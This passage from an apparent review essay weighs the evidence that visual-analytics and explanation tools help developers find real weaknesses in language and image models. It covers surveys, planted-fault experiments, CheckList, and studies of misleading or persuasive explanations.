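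Students who knew more about a method drew better conclusions from its plots, with correlations of 0.65 for PCA and 0.45 for t-SNE. General ability could explain some of this relationship, and specialists in language models would probably score higher than these students. Even so, being able to read the dots wasn't enough to interpret the plots correctly. Xia and colleagues recommend that evaluations report whether participants' knowledge of the underlying method was assumed, measured or supported by the interface. The CommonsenseVIS questionnaire recorded whether participants found the global view easy to understand, but it didn't test whether they could interpret a UMAP plot correctly.

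### The survey of 52 papers

These evaluations follow the normal practice of their field. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined papers on visualisation tools for machine learning. They started with 414 papers and kept only those that explained how a person using the tool could change some part of a machine-learning system. From the 76 that remained, they studied 52 in detail:

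| What the paper contains | Papers out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Case-based analysis | 52 |
| Users' opinions of the tool | 34 |
| At least one action actually taken because of an insight | 27 |
| At least one such action by an expert user | 15 |
| A description or measurement of an action's effect | 19 |
| A measurement of user performance | 8 |

An action could be correcting training labels, removing a layer from a network or changing the learning rate. Most of the 52 papers aimed for concrete improvements of this kind, but 33 gave no concrete evidence of any effect. The exact counts involve some judgement, because the two researchers split the coding about evenly between them.

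Subramonyam and Hullman use the idea of overfitting to explain why successful cases may not carry over to other users. A model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples, and a design team can similarly overfit a tool to its advisers. If the team spends months adjusting the tool to suit a few experts and then asks the same experts to evaluate it, their approval is weak evidence that it will suit anyone else. In three of the 52 papers, the researchers themselves served as the experts. CommonsenseVIS avoids overfitting to its advisers by using different people for design and evaluation. VeriLLMed avoids it in the interviews but not in the cases.

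Familiar datasets create a similar risk, because designers know roughly what a good tool should find in them and can keep adjusting the tool until it does. Nine of the papers used ImageNet, seven CIFAR-10 and six MNIST, all image collections that researchers have studied for years. CommonsenseQA and MedQA are also standard benchmarks, and the link between CommonsenseQA and ConceptNet makes the CommonsenseVIS demonstration easier than most real uses would be.

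Subramonyam and Hullman also found that almost no paper stated what knowledge its users needed. One described a user who knew little about complex modelling but had to interpret residuals and parameter weights. Papers also rarely reported how much searching it took to find a good example. If researchers try 30 regions of a map and publish only the two that gave useful results, a reader may expect the tool to succeed far more often than it does.

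One successful case proves that a tool can help somebody. To show that it usually helps, researchers need many attempts and a baseline for what the same experts would have found without it. The CommonsenseVIS and VeriLLMed cases don't quite prove that the tools can help experts find a real weakness, because nobody confirmed the diagnoses on new examples. They do prove that an expert can use a chart to form a specific, testable suspicion.

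Both papers report accuracy before and after a repair, which only a minority of the 52 surveyed papers did. However, those figures don't confirm the expert's explanation of the original errors.

### The case for small studies

Subramonyam and Hullman accept case studies that are meant to explore a new design and report what the designers learned. They object when papers then claim that the tool improves models in general. Researchers who build these tools have defended case studies on similar grounds.

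Wu, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems*, interviewed 24 researchers about reviewers' criticisms of their systems, then asked 17 how they would respond. (This is a different group from the one that wrote *MedReason*. One member, Huamin Qu, also co-wrote the CommonsenseVIS and VeriLLMed papers.) Some interviewees argued that a tool for a specific problem succeeds if it improves its users' work, and that wider application isn't always the goal. Others conceded that many systems are too complicated to learn and that few teams study them in long-term use.

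The same paper counts the evaluation methods in 30 papers on visual analytics systems from the 2021 IEEE VIS conference. Twenty-two report observing users at work, with an average of 4.7 participants, and three report controlled experiments, with an average of 18. At most two report measuring how well people performed a task, yet 27 list their evaluation as a contribution.

Experiments are rare partly because open-ended analysis is hard to control. Zhang (2026), in *Complex Cognition*, gives the example of comparing several AI models. The goal is vague, since users must decide which features matter and how many models to include. One person may work through the models one at a time while another works feature by feature. If researchers let participants choose their own method, differences between people obscure the tool's effect, but if they impose one, some participants have to work in an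 unfamiliar way and may not finish.

This explains well why experiments are difficult, but it doesn't make case studies better at showing cause and effect. Zhang describes experiments as the only reliable way to establish that a system improves analysis. He found that about 48% of 230 papers on visual analytics systems from 2007 to 2021 used case studies and 32% used interviews, while fewer than 7% used experiments.

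The difficulty is also smaller for tools that look for model weaknesses than for many other analysis tools. Researchers can assign participants to tools at random, let them work however they like, and score only their conclusions. Scoring requires knowing which conclusions are correct, so researchers can build a known fault into a model or its data.

Zhang's compromise is to test a system's core parts separately. For VeriLLMed, one group could use the error-flow diagram with its generated summary and another could use the diagram alone, and both could then predict the model's answers to new cases. Xia and colleagues' study shows that such tests are practical for single charts. But a system whose parts all work can still fail if users can't get from the overview to the right group of questions.

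Zhang also proposes measuring how well people's confidence separates their correct conclusions from their incorrect ones. This would make the 4.40 score for confidence in the CommonsenseVIS study informative by showing whether people were more confident when they were right. If developers are confident only when they are right, they can act on the findings they are confident in without checking each one.

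### Matching claims to evidence

*Chasing Meaning and/or Insight?* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate visualisations in the humanities, separates case studies led by experts in the subject from those led by visualisation researchers and those led by both. According to the survey, readers need to know who led a case study to judge the strength of its evidence.

*RAGExplorer* (2026) presents a system for comparing versions of question-answering tools that retrieve documents before they answer. Four industry experts evaluated it, including two who had contributed to its requirements. The researchers guided them through the paper's two case studies and encouraged them to explore along the way. Such a session can show that experts can follow a successful analysis, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have arrived at the same analysis alone.

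The kinds of evidence in these studies support different claims:

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Case by someone who helped with the design | A well-prepared user can reach a specific suspicion | New users can do the same |
| Case by an outside user | A newcomer can reach one after brief training | Most newcomers will, or the suspicion is correct |
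| Ratings and interviews | People like the tool, and some parts confuse them | The tool improves their conclusions |
| Usage logs | People use some views more than others | The views they use most are the most helpful |
| Comprehension questions | People can answer questions about a display | The tool taught them the answers |
| Accuracy before and after a repair | The changed model or prompt scored differently on that test | The expert's diagnosis was right |
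| Controlled comparison | The tool changed performance on the tasks tested | It will do so for other models and users |

By this standard, Wang and colleagues have good evidence that trained specialists can learn CommonsenseVIS in about half an hour, want to use it, and can form detailed hypotheses with it. They go beyond this evidence when they write that the study shows the system is effective at diagnosing knowledge the model hasn't learned. Xiang and colleagues similarly write in the VeriLLMed abstract that their evaluation demonstrates that the system helps developers identify clinically implausible reasoning. To show this, someone with clinical knowledge would have to confirm that the reasoning developers flagged was implausible. The paper's conclusion is closer to the evidence, describing the system's "potential" to help users uncover recurrent errors.

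## Controlled tests of whether people find real weaknesses

Testing whether a tool helps people find more real weaknesses requires a comparison group that works without the tool and a way to check whether each reported weakness exists. The evaluations of CommonsenseVIS and VeriLLMed had neither.

Researchers can check a reported weakness in two ways. They can plant a fault in the model and see who notices it, or they can let people look for natural faults and then measure the model's accuracy on new examples of the kind each person described. With natural faults, researchers can count false reports but not oversights, because nobody has a full list of a model's weaknesses. Planting a fault shows who missed it, but a planted fault may be easier to spot than a natural one.

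Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, set out how to plant a fault in a text classifier. They recommend a decoy, a pattern in the training data that predicts the label without being a good reason for it. In their example, they took sentences from film reviews, removed every negative sentence that contained "movie", and trained BERT (a 2018 language model) on the rest. The model could then learn that "movie" signals a good review. Two ratios describe a decoy:

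$$\text{productivity} = \frac{\text{examples with the decoy and its most common label}}{\text{examples with the decoy}}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{examples with the decoy}}{\text{all examples}}$$

The productivity of "movie" is 1, because all the remaining sentences with the word are positive. Its coverage is below 3.3%. To confirm that the model had learned the decoy, Idahl and colleagues tested it on ordinary sentences containing "movie", and its accuracy was 47.5%, about chance. This check matters because a participant who reports no fault may be right if the model has not learned the decoy. They also warn against unnatural decoys. An earlier experiment inserted the word "text" into positive sentences and "video" into negative ones, and people could spot the broken grammar without any explanation of the model.

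A sound test also needs a control group that sees only the model's predictions, and it should mix the faulty examples with others. Someone reading the film reviews at random would read about 30 sentences before finding one with "movie", and would need to find several more to see a pattern. An experiment that skips this search will overstate how useful the explanations are. It would also be a poor test of CommonsenseVIS, whose global and subset views are meant to help users search. Including a model with no planted fault would show how often people report problems that aren't there.

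### Describing groups of errors

The most direct test of whether people describe real weaknesses used photographs. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, which automatically group errors that seem to belong together. Both cluster image embeddings while taking into account whether the model was wrong, much as the CommonsenseVIS map does with correctness labels.

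The model was ResNet-18, a small image network from 2015, trained further to detect objects in everyday scenes. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs. Four groups came from each of the two algorithms and four were random samples of the model's errors, and the students didn't know which was which. All the photographs in a group contained the same object, such as a train or broccoli, and red borders marked the ones where the model had missed it. For each group, the student described where the model underperforms, which produced 180 hypotheses.

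Johnson and colleagues then looked for new photographs that matched each description. They used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to rank the candidates, and checked the best matches by hand. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the tested model's accuracy on the described group was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on photographs of that object in general. They dropped 44 hypotheses because they couldn't find 15 matching photographs for each, which left 136.

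| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |

Only Domino's gain over random errors was statistically significant, at 38 points (95% range roughly 19 to 57). PlaneSpot gained 14 points, but its true effect could plausibly be anything from a small loss to a gain of more than 30 points. The percentages and standard errors fit 18 correct out of 51 for random errors, 20 of 41 for PlaneSpot and 32 of 44 for Domino, so the 15-photograph rule excluded more hypotheses for the algorithms than for the random samples. Domino would still lead by 53% to 45% if all 16 of its excluded hypotheses were wrong and all nine of the excluded ones about random errors were right.

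The students found the algorithms' groups easier to describe, and more of the photographs fitted their descriptions. But how well the photographs fitted barely correlated with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all the algorithms' groups.

This happens because the algorithms select for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of all trains and 30% of trains in snow. Among 200 photographs of trains in snow, it would miss 60, and an algorithm could put 15 of those misses into a group of 20 snowy photographs. The model would appear to fail on 75% of trains in snow, even though its error rate in snow is no higher than usual. The CommonsenseVIS user who suspected a weakness with emotions made the same kind of selection by hand.

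Three students described each of the 40 groups that the algorithms produced. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups, and all three differed for 30%. A second analyst using the charts in CommonsenseVIS or VeriLLMed might well have identified a different weakness.

The task covers one step of a developer's work, going from a group of errors to a statement about the model. The students couldn't search the dataset, edit an image or run the model again, and several asked to see more examples. Users of CommonsenseVIS can search the dataset, edit a question and run the model again, which might help them discard false hypotheses. But success rates could also be lower for text, because reading 20 exam cases takes much longer than looking at 20 photographs.

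### Judging defective models

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults and tested whether people could recognise a defective model using attribution maps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered to the prediction. The 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw dog photographs with the model's predictions and the attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

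One model was sound, a second had learned to rely on a misleading signal in its training images, and a third had learned from wrong labels. A fourth had lost the trained weights in its top layer. In the fifth condition, the photographs showed breeds that the model had never learned. Participants firmly rejected the last three conditions, mainly because the predictions were wrong. The model trained on wrong labels received median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 with three attribution methods.

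An ordinary accuracy test would reveal faults of that sort, so no explanation is needed to find them. Attributions ought to help with the misleading signal, but the ratings in that case were less decisive. The medians were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model, and some participants still recommended the defective model. Most of them said that the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but they weren't sure this meant the model was defective.

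In a separate experiment, the maps did show that a model relied on the background. Adebayo and colleagues trained the model on images of birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. It could classify the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, and the attribution methods highlighted them. Attributions were much less informative about wrong labels, because the map for a mislabelled training image looked nearly the same whether the model had learned from the right label or the wrong one.

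All the participants saw attribution maps, so the study can't show how much the maps helped beyond the predictions alone. They may have helped somewhat, because with two of the three methods, the median rating was two points lower for the model with the misleading signal than for the sound one. Participants' reliance on predictions may also be specific to dogs, because people can often see when the predicted breed is wrong.

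The task is also quite different from a developer's search for faults. Participants had to accept or reject a model, not identify what was wrong with it, and the attributions came from gradients in an image network. Still, the uncertainty about unexpected highlights is a concern for anyone building a tool that relies on highlights.

### Finding faults in text models

The evidence from language tasks is closer to developers' work but has weaker checks. For *Errudite* (2019), Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (a third group with a first author named Wu) recruited ten people who had built question-answering models, four graduate students and six people from industry. In 90-minute sessions, the participants examined BiDAF, a 2016 model that answers a question by selecting a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Errudite lets users define a group of examples with a precise query, count the model's successes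 as well as its errors, and apply the same edit to every example in the group.

Four of the ten participants suspected that BiDAF identifies the type of answer it needs but picks the wrong phrase of that type, such as another person's name. Wu and colleagues found 192 errors that fit this description, 5.7% of the total. But the model was right 79% of the time when the paragraph contained a possible distractor, almost the same as the 80% for all questions whose answer is a name, date or similar item. Someone who read only the errors would probably accept the hypothesis, but the participants who had believed it rejected or revised it once they made comparable groups.

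Wu and colleagues also replaced the wrong answer in each of the 192 paragraphs with a meaningless symbol. The model then gave the correct answer in 48% of cases, chose another wrong phrase in 29%, and still selected the same place in 23%. They take the 48% as evidence that the distractor caused those errors. However, removing a model's first choice will often make the correct answer its new first choice, whatever caused the original mistake. Making the same edit to errors where the wrong phrase had a different type from the correct answer would show how much of the 48% is due to distractors.

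Another task showed that people can be confident in their error groups even when those groups differ widely. Participants tried to recreate a category of error from an earlier paper, answers with imprecise boundaries, and rated the accuracy of their versions 4.8 out of 5. Yet their versions contained anywhere from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors. They interpreted "imprecise" in different but sensible ways. One participant allowed up to two extra or missing words on each side, while another looked at how many words the model's answer shared with the correct one.

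Everyone in the study used Errudite, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Participants reported 2.1 findings each on average, and Wu and colleagues collected ratings of these findings rather than testing them on new data. The distractor case is good evidence for the narrower claim that counting the successes in a group can stop people from believing in a false weakness.

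*Beyond Accuracy* (2020), the paper that introduced CheckList, describes a study in which 18 people with at least intermediate experience of language processing tested BERT for two hours. The model classified pairs of questions from the website Quora as duplicates or not. Six participants worked unaided as a comparison group. Another six received short descriptions of capabilities to test, such as handling negation or the order of events, and the last six received both these descriptions and templates for generating test cases.

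| Average per participant | Unaided | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests created | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Tests revealing a bug worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The descriptions alone more than doubled the number of bugs people found, and the templates added less than one per person. A short written list was enough to get people to look in places they would otherwise have ignored. This result is relevant to CommonsenseVIS, whose knowledge graph also gives people an outside account of what the model should know.

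The participants wrote new examples with known answers, so each failure is real for those examples, but it is less certain that each one amounts to a bug. The participants rated severity themselves, although a newcomer who rated the same bugs gave nearly identical totals. A fault counts twice if two tests cover it, and a test with only five examples is weak evidence of a general weakness. Even so, of all the studies with a comparison group, this one has the task most like a developer's search for faults in a text model.

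It also shows that a model with high accuracy can still fail in simple ways. Two models in CheckList's tests had scored about 91% on a benchmark for detecting duplicate questions. Yet one of them treated 98% of question pairs that differed only in "before" and "after" as duplicates. One such pair asked whether it is unhealthy to eat before 10pm and whether it is unhealthy to eat after 10pm.

### Repairing models with explanations

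In related studies, people look at explanations and researchers use their feedback to change the model. If the changed model does better on new text, the feedback must have been useful. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviewed 15 such studies, published between 2009 and 2021.

In a 2016 study, crowd workers who were not specialists saw ten predictions from a simple text classifier, with a score for how much each word had mattered. They marked the words that should not have mattered, and the researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model. After each of three rounds, the model did better on data it hadn't trained on. This is stronger evidence that people found real weaknesses than an opinion survey would be.

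The conditions were favourable, though, because the texts came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions full of accidental clues, such as the punctuation habits of frequent contributors. Five of the 15 studies used this collection. Deleting a word works when that word is misleading on its own, as "dvd" was in the DeepNLPVis case, but not when the model has to combine clues, as in the air-conditioning question.

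Most of the models also differ greatly from current ones. Thirteen of the studies included text classification, often with methods that only count words, and just two used models of BERT's generation. Four studies simulated the feedback instead of collecting it from people. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni left out research that reveals faults without fixing them, so their review can't show how often people identify a fault correctly.

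One of the reviewed systems, FIND, worked better on conspicuous problems, such as gender bias in a detector of abusive language, than on subtle ones, such as a change in the type of product being reviewed. It gave users a summary of the whole model rather than explanations of single predictions, and this may have hidden the subtler faults. But if a system explains single predictions, someone has to read a great many explanations. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest trying explanations for groups of predictions, which none of the 15 studies had tested. The subset view in CommonsenseVIS offers something close to this.

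### How correct an explanation needs to be

Developers of attribution methods usually assume that more faithful explanations help people understand the model better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people. A simulated AI sorted curves into two classes by whether one short stretch of each curve contained an added peak or an added valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made the right stretch hard to find, so a heatmap highlighted it.

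Each participant belonged to one of four groups. In the first, the highlight covered the right stretch exactly. In the others, Baer and colleagues shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Highlight in the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who could state the rule |
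|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Performance was clearly lower at 70% than at 100%, by 0.76 standard deviations, and at 55% it was lower by 0.87. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, presumably because people were already close to guessing. The result for 85% was inconclusive, since the true effect could be a loss of 15 percentage points or no loss at all. It is still unclear whether users would benefit from the better of two attribution methods that differ by this much.

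Many people could not reliably predict the AI even with a perfect highlight. In the first group, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could state the rule the AI followed. This matters for developers, who need to put a weakness into words before they can test it.

People also overestimated what they had learned. In the group with the least accurate highlights, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guesses. Participants' ratings correlated with their performance only when the highlights were fully correct, and even then the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43. The CommonsenseVIS evaluation relied heavily on such ratings.

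The experiment isolates one property of an explanation very well, but it differs greatly from debugging. The AI always followed the intended rule, so there was no fault to find. Every participant saw highlights, so the study can't compare a poor explanation with none. The curves were also meaningless by design, whereas a developer reading a commonsense question can often tell that a highlight is in an odd place.

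### Explanations that persuade

Written reasoning of the kind VeriLLMed displays carries a different risk, because it may convince people that a wrong answer is right. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. The questions came from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, so most participants couldn't solve them. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

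One group of 25 people saw only the answer. Four other groups of 25 also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
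| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones better with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, and the full reasoning helped as much as the two-sided arguments. These results only weakly support the study's conclusion that the reasoning and the one-sided argument are persuasive without being informative, and that only the two-sided version helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group given no explanation, at 47.3%. Palod and colleagues suggest that those participants knew too little to judge the answers.

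The differences in accepting wrong answers are also small for a study of this size. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of about seven points. Acceptance of wrong answers was four points higher with the one-sided argument and seven points lower with the two-sided version, and either difference could be due to chance. The 14-point rise in accepting right answers with either the full reasoning or the one-sided argument is more convincing.

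The helpfulness ratings are a clearer warning. Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how R1 had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the argument afterwards, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct, and the argument had no connection to how R1 reached it.

Unlike these participants, developers who use VeriLLMed have an answer key, so they won't mistake a wrong diagnosis for a right one. They could still accept a false explanation of why the model went wrong, especially when a language model summarises the errors in confident prose. They have no answer key for these explanations, and the experiment didn't test how well people judge them.

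### Removing the knowledge graph or the charts

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people find more real weaknesses with a tool like CommonsenseVIS or VeriLLMed than they do when its knowledge graph is removed or its linked views are replaced with a plain list. Nor does any appear to have compared such a tool with an automated search for failures, such as CLEAR, which produces lists of issues. Two experiments from 2023 come fairly close to the first two comparisons.

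In *Beyond Testers' Biases*, Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) removed a knowledge base from Weaver, their tool for testing language models. Weaver asks a language model to list concepts related to a topic, using 25 relations from ConceptNet. For "online toxicity", it might suggest that people spread toxicity by spreading misinformation. The tester then chooses which concepts to write test cases for.

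Twenty graduate students tested the 2022 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, on its ability to judge whether a text supports or opposes a cause. Each student spent half an hour on a task about feminism and half an hour on one about climate change, using the knowledge base for only one of them. Yang and colleagues varied the order. The tool suggested individual test cases both with and without the knowledge base.

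With the knowledge base, students identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing, and the concepts covered a wider range of subjects. That count favours Weaver, since it shows suggestions on the screen for people to select. But students found about 11 failing tests with or without the knowledge base. Yang and colleagues expect that people without it would run out of ideas in a longer session, which is plausible but untested.

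The evaluation of Weaver only partly tests what ConceptNet does in CommonsenseVIS. Weaver has no attribution scores, and it uses its knowledge base to suggest new tests rather than to judge which words a model should have relied on. Errors in its knowledge base therefore do less harm than errors in a graph used for that judgment.

The experiment most relevant to the charts is in *DeepLens* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Models often make errors on texts that differ from their training data, and DeepLens helps developers find such texts. It groups similar texts on a map, shows the frequent words in each group, and highlights important words in single texts. The 24 programmers in the study used both the full system and a version without the map or the highlights. They found an average of 3.54 types of unusual text with the full system and 1.25 with the reduced version. Their median confidence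 was 6 out of 7 with the full system and 5 with the reduced version.

That is a large effect, but it probably overstates how much the same charts would help people find model errors. When the task is to list types of text, a map that groups texts by topic gives people much of the answer. A developer looking at a group of wrong answers still has to work out what the model failed to learn. Song and colleagues also removed the map and the highlights together, so their result can't show which of the two helped. *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples* (2023) describes a design for studying how people find model errors, although with images. One group could search only with a query language, and the other also had interactive charts.
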